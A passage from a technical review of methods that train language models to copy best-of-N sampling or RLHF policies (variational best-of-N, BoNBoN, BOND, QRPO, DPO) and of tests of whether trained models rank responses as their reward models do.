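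where q is the reward quantile of the copy's response. This is the RLHF objective with the logarithm of the quantile in place of the score, and N sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm punishes bad responses more than it rewards good ones. Falling from quantile 0.5 to 0.05 costs 2.3, while rising from 0.5 to 1 gains only 0.7.

The method needs a quantile for every response it trains on, so the team sampled and scored reference responses for each prompt before training. Quantile estimates from 250 samples per prompt were statistically indistinguishable from estimates from 600 on all 5,000 training prompts. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since with N = 10, models trained on estimates from 32 samples were competitive with those trained on estimates from more. Collecting the samples took ten minutes on one GPU.

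In the main test, the team trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. The reward was a sentiment classifier's probability that the review was positive. Each prompt was the opening of a real review, and the team reserved 512 prompts for testing. They trained about 32 copies with each method, varying N or β, and measured each copy's KL divergence, mean reward and win rate against the reference model.

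They then counted how often each method appeared on the Pareto front, the set of copies that no other copy beats on both KL divergence and score. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and BoNBoN is Gui and colleagues' method for copying best-of-N.

| Method | Share of the front, win rate against KL | Share of the front, mean reward against KL |
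|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

These shares are a crude measure because they count copies and ignore distances, so a method that came a close second everywhere would have a share of zero. They also leave out best-of-N, which did better than every trained copy. Its KL divergence and win rate in the plots come from formulas rather than measurements. The KL formula gives an upper bound, so best-of-N's true lead may be larger than it appears.

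### Why the measure reverses DPO and PPO

DPO has a much higher win rate than PPO but a much lower mean reward. Amini and colleagues suggest only that this might be because DPO's loss is contrastive.

Suppose half the prompts open with praise, and the scores of the reference model's reviews are spread evenly between 0.96 and 1. The other half open with "Horrible", and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. One policy acts like best-of-4 on every prompt. Another acts like the reference model on the first half and like best-of-8 on the second.

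| Policy | Average KL divergence | Win rate | Gain in mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 everywhere | 0.64 | 80% | 0.126 |
| Best-of-8 on "Horrible" prompts only | 0.60 | 69% | 0.156 |

The first policy wins more often, but the second gains more reward with slightly less KL divergence because it makes its changes where there is more reward to gain.

PPO's objective favours the second policy. In the exact RLHF solution with β = 0.1, when the opening contains praise, the factor e^(r/β) is at most 1.5 times as large for the best review as for the worst, but when the opening is "Horrible", it is about 3,000 times as large. DPO learns from pairs labelled only with which review scored higher, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 0.7, and DPO improves its ranking on both kinds of prompt. Breaking down the results by prompt would test this explanation.

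Win rate is the more relevant measure for a copy of best-of-N, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. Mean reward is more relevant for a copy of an RLHF policy. If a paper reports only one of these measures, that choice partly determines which method appears better.

### Summaries and sampling temperature

In a second experiment, Amini and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, with N = 100. A 2.8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the training signal, and a separate 6.9-billion-parameter one scored the results. Using a separate model reduces the problem of evaluating a method with the same scores it trained on, but the two reward models come from the same family and learned the same task, so they probably share some mistakes.

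Best-of-100 had the highest win rates and mean rewards, and variational best-of-N came closest to it. Variational best-of-N clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but the two were about equal at 0.75 and 1. Lower temperatures concentrate a model's output on its most likely words. DPO and BoNBoN were competitive only at low temperatures, and at high ones their mean rewards fell to around the reference model's or below.

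Sampling temperature matters for fidelity because the copy's own probabilities apply at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature produces a different policy, which can hide bad responses that the copy still makes too likely. Results for DPO at temperature 0.25 are therefore weak evidence of whether it learned the best-of-N distribution. Testers should report results at temperature 1 as well as at the temperature they plan to use.

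The team trained only on posts from two relationship forums and tested on posts from both those forums and others. They mostly found no significant difference between the two sets of forums, which is encouraging, though the task in both was to write a short summary of a Reddit post.

### Learning from the best and worst of eight

Variational best-of-N samples from the copy throughout training. Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN instead trains on a fixed dataset. For each prompt, they drew eight responses from the reference model and kept the best and the worst.

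BoNBoN combines two objectives. The first raises the probability of the best response, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The second sets a target for how much training should change the log ratio of the best response's probability to the worst's. Best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by N × q^(N−1), where q is the fraction of the original model's responses that score lower, so the log ratio should change by N − 1 times the difference in log q between the two responses. The average of log q is −1/N for the best of N responses and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) for the worst. The target is therefore (N − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1)), which is about 18.1 for N = 8. DPO has no such target and can always lower its loss by increasing the ratio further.

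Each objective does poorly alone. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best responses improved only marginally on the reference model. Training on the ratio alone can lower the probability of both responses, as long as the probability of the worse one falls further. In practice, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses.

The experiments used Pythia 2.8B to write summaries and single dialogue replies. Gui and colleagues relabelled the training data with an existing reward model and also used that model as the judge. In one comparison of dialogue copies, BoNBoN won about 85% of the time against the reference model. The best-of-8 sampling it was trained to copy should win 88.9% of the time, and best-of-6 would win 85.7%, so by this measure the copy performed about as well as best-of-6. DPO and a related method, IPO (identity preference optimisation), needed much larger changes to the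 reference model to reach similar win rates, and some of their copies wrote responses nearly twice as long as the reference model's.

These results are hard to reconcile with BoNBoN's 4% and 7% shares of the Pareto front in the film-review test. Amini and colleagues used a different task and reward model, varied N between 1 and 512, and included PPO, whereas Gui and colleagues' baselines were DPO and IPO. Any of these differences could have contributed to the discrepancy. Each team may also have tuned its own method more carefully than the other's.

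### Measuring the distance from best-of-N

A win rate can miss differences between two distributions, so it is better to measure the distance between the copy and best-of-N directly, as Sessa and colleagues did in a test of their method, BOND. KL divergence is not symmetric, so it can be measured in two directions. The backward KL averages over the copy's responses and penalises those that best-of-N rarely returns. The forward KL averages over best-of-N's responses and penalises the copy for leaving out those that best-of-N often returns.

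On the bread prompt, for example, best-of-4 returns A (the likely cause) 34% of the time, B (the list of causes) 65% and C (the bakery) 1%.

| Copy | A | B | C | Backward KL from best-of-4 | Forward KL from best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp copy | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0.94 | 1.90 |
| Flat copy | 36% | 33% | 31% | 0.92 | 0.39 |

The two copies are about equally bad by backward KL, but the sharp copy is much worse by forward KL because it has almost stopped writing B. The flat copy's many trips to the bakery raise its forward KL only slightly. A tester who reports only one of these numbers could miss a serious fault.

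Sessa and colleagues trained T5, an older language model, to write one-sentence summaries of news articles from the XSum dataset. The reward model scored whether the article supported the summary. For N = 4, 8 and 16, they compared training on forward KL, on backward KL and on an equal mixture of the two. The mixture reduced both distances, whereas training on one tended to do little to reduce the other. The mixture also raised the average log quantile about as much as backward KL did, and more than forward KL. During the tests, they estimated the best-of-N distribution from 32 reference samples per prompt, which is coarse for N = 16 because the quantiles move in steps of about 0.03 and the formula raises them to the 15th power.

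This is the most direct evidence here that a trained model can approach the best-of-N distribution rather than just score well, but it comes from a small model and a narrow task with short outputs.

### Copies with no fixed N

Large values of N make the target hard to estimate, so Sessa and colleagues also tried copying best-of-N in stages. Applying best-of-2 to the outputs of best-of-2 gives best-of-4, and each further round doubles N. In the XSum test, copying in stages gave essentially the same trade-off between quantile and KL divergence as training on a fixed N.

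The full-scale version, J-BOND, applies best-of-2 to a slowly moving average of the copy's own past weights. It draws two comparison responses per prompt. The copy's response receives a penalty of log 16 if it scores below both of them, and no penalty otherwise. A median response has a one in four chance of scoring below both, so its average penalty is log 2, the same as under the log-quantile objective. At other quantiles, the two penalties match only approximately.

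Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B, an open Google model, with J-BOND. They compared this method with RLHF using REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, at four penalty strengths. J-BOND achieved more reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did at any of the four strengths. They then compared the best checkpoints from each method on other tests.

| Test | RLHF | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Score against Mixtral 8x7B, judged by Gemini (−1.5 to 1.5) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
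| Score against Mistral 7B v2, judged by Gemini | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 45.4% | 54.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 26.6% | 31.2% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 26.8% | 28.0% |

The gains in the judged comparisons are very small. The gains on GSM8K and GPQA are larger, but a copy could improve at school mathematics without following the reward model more closely, so these scores are evidence about usefulness rather than fidelity. J-BOND is also harder to test as a copy, because its target changes during training and there is no particular N whose best-of-N policy it should match.

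J-BOND also beat variational best-of-N on Gemma 7B, for N between 4 and 512. But Sessa and colleagues used their own version of variational best-of-N, which replaced the original's careful quantile estimates with J-BOND's two-sample penalty. They explain that the original method requires too much computation with millions of prompts. That is a fair reason for the change, but it means the comparison does not show which objective produces the more faithful copy.

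Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, worked out what repeated best-of-N converges to. Without a pull back towards the reference model, it converges to a policy that writes only top-scoring responses, which no longer matches best-of-N for any finite N. If each round mixes some of the reference model back in, it converges to the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete on the logarithm of their win rate, with a KL penalty. Their method, WIND, solves a simpler game that uses the win rate itself and has almost the same solution when the penalty is small.

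The WIND paper trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model, for three rounds with 20,000 prompts in each. WIND ended with 77.2% on GSM8K, against 76.1% for a variant of J-BOND and 74.9% for SPPO, a method in which the model competes with itself. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, WIND scored 8.20, the J-BOND variant 7.78 and SPPO 7.91. WIND also took less time to run. But the paper scores the trained models on benchmarks rather than against best-of-N, so the results show that WIND improves a model quickly, but not how faithfully it copies best-of-N.

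### Fitting scores and quantiles directly

Best-of-N and win-or-lose labels both discard the size of the gaps between scores. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) keep this information by training the copy so that, for each pair of responses, the difference in implicit reward equals the difference in the reward model's scores. On the bread prompt, the targets would be 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C. DPO would receive only the labels "A beat B" and "B beat C", and it could keep lowering its loss by widening both gaps in implicit reward.

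Fisch and colleagues prove that if every response appears in only one training pair, DPO's best solutions include policies that give almost no probability to any response in the training data, even the preferred ones. A policy only has to make the rejected responses vanishingly rare compared with the preferred ones. Raising β slows the drift towards such a policy but does not change where it ends. Training the policy to match the reward model's score differences no longer rewards making the rejected responses ever rarer, and with sufficiently varied pairs it has the same solution as RLHF.

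A pessimistic version of reward model distillation trains against a family of plausible reward models and maximises the worst-case improvement. Reward model distillation, and the pessimistic version in particular, performed about as well as DPO and IPO when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better when they were biased. The pessimistic version deliberately gives up fidelity to any single reward model, which is sensible when the reward model may be wrong but would lower the distilled policy's scores on every measure in this section.

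Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, give each response its own target, so they don't need pairs. These targets depend on the constant that makes the RLHF solution's probabilities add up to one. They calculate that estimating this constant from samples would take about 10^40 responses for normally distributed scores and β = 0.1. They therefore replace scores with quantiles. The reference model's quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so the constant is β(e^(1/β) − 1).

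With β = 0.1, the target multiplies the probability of the best response by 10 and that of a median response by 0.07, and it leaves the probability of a response at quantile 0.77 unchanged. Gui and colleagues proved that this policy has the highest possible win rate for its KL divergence. It is close to best-of-11, and in general the target approximates best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1.

The experiments compared this method, QRPO, with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for length. Each method had 225 training runs, an unusually thorough search. The table shows mean scores on Magpie-Air, one of the two chat datasets. The scores come from ArmoRM, the reward model that also supplied the training signal. The adjusted scores correct for response length.

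| Method | Llama 8B, adjusted | Llama 8B, raw | Mistral 7B, adjusted | Mistral 7B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| DPO | 0.190 | 0.194 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| REBEL | 0.189 | 0.194 | 0.188 | 0.186 |
| SimPO | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| QRPO | 0.201 | 0.197 | 0.189 | 0.189 |

QRPO has a small lead on Llama after adjusting the scores for length, and none on Mistral. The experiments had no best-of-N baseline, so the scores can't be used to work out how much of the available gain any method captured. Many of the best copies used β = 0.003, which corresponds to a target of roughly best-of-334. Comparing against that target would take a lot of compute, but would only have to be done on the test prompts.

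The quantile estimates were also very rough. On Magpie-Air, the best QRPO models used a single reference response per prompt, so every estimated quantile was either 0 or 1. One was enough because a stronger model had written the training responses, most of which would have beaten the reference model's. When the reference model wrote the training responses, using more reference responses steadily improved the results.

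Matrenok and colleagues also found a length bias that mean scores would not reveal. ArmoRM was trained not to favour long responses, but in the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air with DPO and SimPO, longer responses tended to have a higher implicit reward. QRPO and REBEL, which used ArmoRM's scores rather than win-or-lose labels, showed no such trend. Turning scores into labels apparently gave the copies a preference that the reward model didn't have. However, QRPO's Llama copy trained on the second dataset, UltraFeedback, seems to have given long answers, since it won 65.6% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark before adjustment for length and only 49.8% after.

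### Why imitating the winners falls short

The simplest way to copy best-of-N is to fine-tune on its outputs. This did poorly in every experiment that tried it, although in theory the policy that best predicts those outputs is best-of-N itself. Amini and colleagues trained 32 such copies with N between 10 and 600, and none reached the Pareto front, because they moved too far from the reference model for the reward they gained. Gui and colleagues saw only marginal gains. Sessa and colleagues' forward KL objective, which is equivalent to this fine-tuning, lagged on reward quantiles. On LeetCode programming problems, Matrenok and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correct solutions lowered the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 18.8%, while QRPO raised it to 32.7%.

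Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, tested whether more data would let a student image model match its teacher's reward. They used reinforcement learning to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, to score well with a reward model called ImageReward. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original generator on the trained model's images. This student saw about 50 times as many examples as its teacher had, but its reward levelled off well below the teacher's. Neither unfamiliar prompts nor limited capacity explains the gap, because the student also fell short on the prompts it had trained on and had the same architecture as the teacher.

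In a second test, with a different image model, the student trained on about 52 million of its teacher's images over 900,000 steps. The team measured how far the statistics of the student's images were from those of real photographs. The student improved quickly at first, then stopped well short of the teacher on all four versions of this measure.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues blame the training objective. These generators turn noise into an image in many small steps, and the student is trained to minimise its average squared error at each step. A few wrong pixels barely change that error, but they can deform a hand and sharply lower the reward. Early mistakes also lead the student into states that did not occur in training, where it makes more mistakes. The team proves that, in the worst case, the reward can be very low even when the training error is arbitrarily small.

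The result carries over only partly to language models, because their training loss limits how much reward the copy can lose. That loss directly measures the forward KL divergence, and by Pinsker's inequality, mean reward can drop by at most the reward's range times √(KL/2). But the KL divergence adds up over the whole response. An error of 0.001 per token, which would be hard to notice in a training curve, comes to 0.2 over 200 tokens, which allows a drop of up to 32% of the range. A low training loss is therefore not enough to show that a copy has kept its teacher's reward, so the developer has to score samples from the copy itself.

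## Tests of whether trained models rank responses as they were taught to

Scoring a copy's samples measures how good its responses are, but not whether it has learned the reward model's order of preference. A ranking test checks which of two existing responses to the same prompt the copy ranks higher. Several teams have run such tests on trained models since 2024, and many of the results are close to chance. This is partly because the models did not fully learn the ranking and partly because of how the testers inferred a ranking from the model.

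### Two rankings from one policy

As in the bread example, a policy can order two responses one way by raw likelihood and the other way by implicit reward, which counts only how far training raised or lowered each response's probability. One equation links the two rankings:

log(π(A)/π(B)) = (implicit reward of A − implicit reward of B)/β + log(π₀(A)/π₀(B))

The left side gives the ranking by raw likelihood, and the last term is the reference model's own preference. The rankings by raw likelihood and implicit reward disagree when the reference model favoured B by more than training has shifted the log ratio toward A. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model scores A above B by 0.4, which corresponds to a 60/40 preference. A copy that reproduces this gap exactly has added 4 to the log ratio. If the reference model's log ratio was −10, the copy's is −6, so it writes B about 400 times as often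 as A even though its implicit reward matches the reward model's preference exactly.

A response's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so small differences per token can add up to a large ratio between responses. Over 100 tokens, an average difference of only 0.1 per token in B's favor gives a log ratio of −10, which makes B 22,000 times as probable as A.

Whether to rank responses by implicit reward or raw likelihood depends on what the copy is meant to reproduce. For a perfect copy of the exact RLHF solution or of best-of-N, implicit reward orders every pair correctly, but raw likelihood may not. Raw likelihood is the right test for a copy that should give each response a probability proportional to e^r, like the matched copy in the bread example.

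Length also distorts rankings by raw likelihood. A 20-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a log probability of −13.9. A 60-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 scores −21.4, so it ranks lower even though each of its tokens is more predictable. Length normalisation divides the log probability by the number of tokens, which gives −0.69 and −0.36 and reverses the order. But Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood, so this ranking may not describe what the model will write.

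### Ranking accuracy in released models

Chen and colleagues tested ten reference models and four preference-tuned ones (Llama 2 7B Chat, Tulu 2 7B DPO, Zephyr 7B DPO and Gemma 7B IT) on 1,000 random examples from each of six preference datasets. The datasets include dialogues with an assistant (HH-RLHF), Reddit replies (SHP) and general instructions (Alpaca Farm). The labels came from crowdworkers, votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and GPT-4, among other sources. Two of the tuned models have a released version from before DPO, which allows a direct comparison of each model before and after that training.

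| Model | HH-RLHF, raw | HH-RLHF, normalised | SHP, raw | SHP, normalised | Alpaca Farm, raw | Alpaca Farm, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr before DPO | 46.2% | 49.5% | 23.5% | 43.9% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 23.4% | 42.5% | 42.1% | 54.3% |
| Tulu 2 before DPO | 46.7% | 51.8% | 23.4% | 44.4% | 41.9% | 53.2% |
| Tulu 2 after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 23.4% | 45.3% | 42.1% | 53.4% |

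DPO changed none of these figures by more than 1.4 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of a test on 1,000 pairs. The raw figures are below 50%, probably because people tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower probabilities. On SHP, people preferred the less probable response in more than three-quarters of pairs.

The overall finding that most tuned models score below 60% should be read with care because it mixes two measures. On UltraFeedback, each prompt has four responses, and a model's ranking counts as correct only if all four are in the right order. Random guessing would succeed one time in 24, or 4.2%, and every model scored between 1.2% and 3.5%. The main exception above 60% is a synthetic dataset on which most models exceeded 90% after length normalisation. Zephyr scored 94.3% there before DPO and 95.1% after it, so preference training explains little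 of the high score.

Low accuracy is a fault only if a perfectly trained model would score higher. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated the accuracy that an exact solution of the RLHF or DPO problem would reach. Their formula, given in the first section, combines the reference model's odds with the preference odds, so it needs the share of people who preferred each response. They estimated that share from Alpaca Farm, which has four votes per pair. They didn't know every model's β, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10.

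| Model | Raw accuracy | Ideal raw accuracy, median (range) | Normalised accuracy | Ideal normalised accuracy, median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% (90–100%) | 54% | 98% (86–100%) |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% (91–100%) | 53% | 97% (87–100%) |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% (67–100%) | 54% | 73% (73–97%) |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% (91–100%) | 53% | 97% (87–100%) |

The gap between actual and median ideal accuracy runs from 19 to 59 points, which probably overstates how badly training failed. First, the calculation treats a unanimous vote of four people as a preference of about 99.9%. With β = 0.1, that would overturn a reference log ratio of 69, whereas a true preference of 85% would overturn only 17. Second, the ideal model was fitted to these exact pairs, while the released models learned from other data, so training runs on known data are better evidence.

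### Why DPO leaves wrong pairs wrong

Chen and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds each. They followed 1,000 training pairs and recorded which ones changed order when ranked by raw likelihood. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. The loss kept falling mostly because the margins grew on pairs already in the right order. Accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

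The DPO loss explains how this can happen. On one pair, it is

loss = −log σ(β(m + c))

where m is the copy's log ratio, log(π(preferred)/π(rejected)), and c is the reference model's log ratio the other way up, log(π₀(rejected)/π₀(preferred)). A positive c means that the reference model favours the wrong response. The copy has the pair right by raw likelihood when m is at least 0, which makes β(m + c) at least βc. Because −log σ falls as its argument rises, the pair is in the right order exactly when

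loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

Before training, the copy and the reference model are identical, so every pair starts with a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The table shows how far the loss must fall when β is 0.1.

| c | How the reference model treats the pair | Loss needed for the right order |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | Favours the preferred response | 1.313 |
| 0 | Favours neither | 0.693 |
| 10 | Favours the rejected response | 0.313 |
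| 50 | Strongly favours the rejected response | 0.007 |

The loss threshold for ranking a pair correctly by implicit reward is always 0.693, regardless of the reference model. At c = 10, a copy with a loss between 0.313 and 0.693 ranks the pair correctly by implicit reward but incorrectly by raw likelihood. For example, a copy that exactly reproduces the preference in the earlier 60/40 pair has a loss of 0.513, and it would have to exaggerate that preference to at least 73/27 to reverse the raw order. A faithful copy should therefore leave some of the reference model's misranked pairs uncorrected, though the Alpaca Farm calculation suggests that an exact solution would correct most of them at ordinary values of β.

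Some values of c are very large. In one HH-RLHF conversation about internet privacy services, annotators preferred a long paragraph of advice to "You're welcome." The reference model's log ratio was 457.6, mainly because the short reply is much more probable. With β = 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about 10^−20 for the model to rank the advice higher. After training, the loss averaged 3.05 over three seeds, well above where it started, so the copies had moved the wrong way even by implicit reward. The hardest pairs were much longer than the easy ones, and the easy ones tended to have clearer preferences.

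IPO has a stricter limit because it trains towards a fixed increase in the log ratio. If the reference model favours the wrong response by more than that increase, the pair stays in the wrong order even at zero loss.

### Ranking agreement and win rate

Ranking accuracy is easier to measure than win rate, but it doesn't always predict the quality of what a model writes. Chen and colleagues compared the two while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses. Both rose early in training. As the weights moved further from the reference model's, accuracy continued to rise but win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving.

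They then varied the weight of the reference model in the DPO loss and trained nine models. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when that weight was high, which keeps the trained model close to the reference model, but not when it was low. They speculate that widening the margins too far damages the writing ability that the model gained in pretraining. They measured distance from the reference model in model weights rather than in KL divergence. *AMaPO* (2025) still uses ranking accuracy as its main tool for analysing training, on the grounds that it predicts performance within a certain range of KL divergence.

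Accuracy measured with implicit reward doesn't track win rate either. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. For DPO and SLiC, implicit reward accuracy had little or no correlation with GPT-4 win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, the correlation disappeared.

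Users see only what a model writes, so its ranking of responses that it would almost never write may not matter much. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) provides some support for this objection. It used an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which compares two responses directly, to relabel the training pairs and judge the results. The trained policies all had 770 million parameters. Offline policies learned from the fixed pairs, while online policies learned from their own samples, labeled by a smaller model trained on the large model's choices. By implicit reward, the offline policies ordered 60% to 70% of the dataset pairs correctly, and the online policies 50% or slightly less. Yet the online policies generally wrote better responses, as judged by the large model.

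The probability of the preferred responses fell in every experiment, and it fell most in the offline ones. The offline policies still became more accurate at ranking because the probability of the rejected responses fell even more.

However, unfamiliar responses don't seem to be the whole problem. In the same experiments, the policies, including the online ones, did no better than chance at ranking even their own samples. The exact RLHF solution should rank its own samples correctly, so this is evidence that all of these policies were far from it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because samples from one policy are often similar in quality, which makes them hard to rank.

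By contrast, the later paper *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that Zephyr 7B's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preferences more often than two separate reward models did. On 500 pairs of responses written by Zephyr, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8%, compared with 62.4% for a reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 preferences. But each pair consisted of the best and worst of 16 responses according to Zephyr's implicit reward, adjusted for length. This left out the pairs on which the implicit reward was nearly tied, so 69.8% is probably higher than it would be on random pairs.

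A model can also rank well without being able to produce the responses it ranks highly. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia 1B on pairs of proposed routes through a graph, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. The trained model's implicit reward ranked the correct route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never produced a correct route itself. They prove that this is possible in general, because ranking correct responses higher only requires their probability to grow by a constant factor. If the reference model gives correct responses a total probability of one in a billion, a 1,000-fold increase only raises it to one in a million.

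Ranking agreement and the quality of a copy's writing are therefore poor guides to each other, so a test of fidelity needs to measure both.

### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

A DPO copy can learn which response is preferred in each training pair and still fail to apply the same preferences to new responses. One test compares its implicit reward with the score from an ordinary reward model, called an explicit reward model in this literature, trained on the same pairs. The explicit model computes its score with an extra layer on top of a language model's internal representation of the whole response.

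Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit and explicit reward models using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. On held-out data from the training source, the two types did about equally well, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

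They also used Gemma 2B to test two kinds of change separately. In one test, they kept the type of prompt but took the responses from a different model, Llama 3 8B. In the other, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward did worse in both.

Razin and colleagues traced the problem to how explicit and implicit reward models learn. Training that raises an explicit reward model's score for one response also tends to raise its scores for responses with similar internal representations, and these responses usually have similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Making "Yes" more likely at the start of a response leaves less probability for other openings such as "Sure", so training on one wording can lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase.

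In a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed internal representations, the implicit reward's accuracy provably stays at chance on tokens absent from the training data. An explicit reward model can still rank those tokens correctly if its representations are well organised.

They then tested the idea with four small language models and prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. In the training data, four ways of agreeing ranked above four ways of disagreeing. Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. When the team paraphrased the responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. That is far below chance, so training had reversed the preference for the new wordings.

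Ordinary preference data produced smaller effects. Razin and colleagues trained both types from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, first on UltraFeedback (general chat) and then on RewardMATH (mathematics). They tested the chat models on new wording using paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
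| Chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward was worse on new wording in both cases, but it was about 10 points better when models trained on chat ranked answers in mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage. Because of it, the conclusion that implicit rewards generalise worse is too broad. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that they depend more on exact wording.

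The reward model being copied is usually explicit, while a DPO copy's ranking is implicit, so the two could agree on responses worded like the training data and disagree on paraphrases. These experiments don't show how often that happens, because they compared each type of reward with labels, not with the other type. They also tested implicit rewards trained on fixed pairs, and copies trained on their own samples may behave differently.

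*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, found a similar gap between released models. The implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly and identified the best of several responses 31.1% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model, scored 70.0% and 49.2%. The two models were trained on different data, so the type of reward model may account for only part of the difference.

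### Testing against the reward model itself

Most of these tests compared models with preference labels from a dataset, not with the scores of the reward model they were supposed to copy. For example, Meta trained Llama 2 7B Chat against its own reward models, but the ranking test used other people's labels. If a reward model agrees with the labels on 70% of pairs, a perfect copy also scores 70%, which looks like a training failure. The experiments with the 11-billion-parameter preference model avoid this problem for the offline policies, because the same model produced their training labels and the test labels.

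A simple, direct test is to count how many pairs of responses the copy and the reward model put in the same order. For each test prompt, the tester collects several responses, scores them with the reward model and computes their implicit rewards under the copy. The tester leaves out the constant β because it doesn't affect the order.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that implicit rewards, like a reward model's scores, are not comparable between prompts, so a test can compare only responses to the same prompt. The test also needs a rule for ties, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives them half credit.

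Eight responses per prompt make 28 pairs. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank correlation, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in reverse order, so 80% agreement without ties is a tau of 0.6. Because the pairs share responses, they are not independent, and the margin of error should be calculated from the variation between prompts.

Research on evaluating reward models supports using more than two responses per prompt. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that measures based on five responses per prompt were better than accuracy on single pairs at predicting how far a policy trained with the reward model would fall short. Part of that advantage may come just from testing more responses.

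*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that two measures of rank correlation, Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation, had almost no relationship with how much people liked the models after DPO. Those correlations compared rankings of whole language models, though, which averages away most of the information about individual responses.

An average correlation can also hide prompts where it is negative. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) usefully reports the mean correlation, the median and the share of prompts with a positive correlation. In one comparison of two automatic judges on arithmetic problems, the mean was 0.15 and the median 0.19, but the correlation was positive on only 62% of the problems.

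Evaluators should also break down the result by the size of the reward model's score gap. The two hypothetical copies below both agree with the reward model on 80% of pairs.

| Score gap | Share of pairs | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 40% | 55% | 80% |
| 0.5 to 2 | 40% | 95% | 80% |
| Over 2 | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| All pairs | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Copy 1 makes most of its mistakes where the reward model has little preference, and none where the preference is strong. Copy 2 reverses a fifth of the strong preferences, which is much more serious.

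Agreement should be reported separately for each source of responses. Samples from the reference model cover the responses that best-of-N would choose from, and the copy's own samples cover what users will see. Responses from other models and paraphrases show whether the preferences extend beyond familiar wording. Pairs of the copy's own samples are likely to have small score gaps, and if most are nearly tied, agreement could fall to chance even if the copy is just as faithful there. Agreement can therefore be compared across sources only for pairs with similar gaps.

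## Experiments that put the preferences into a prompt

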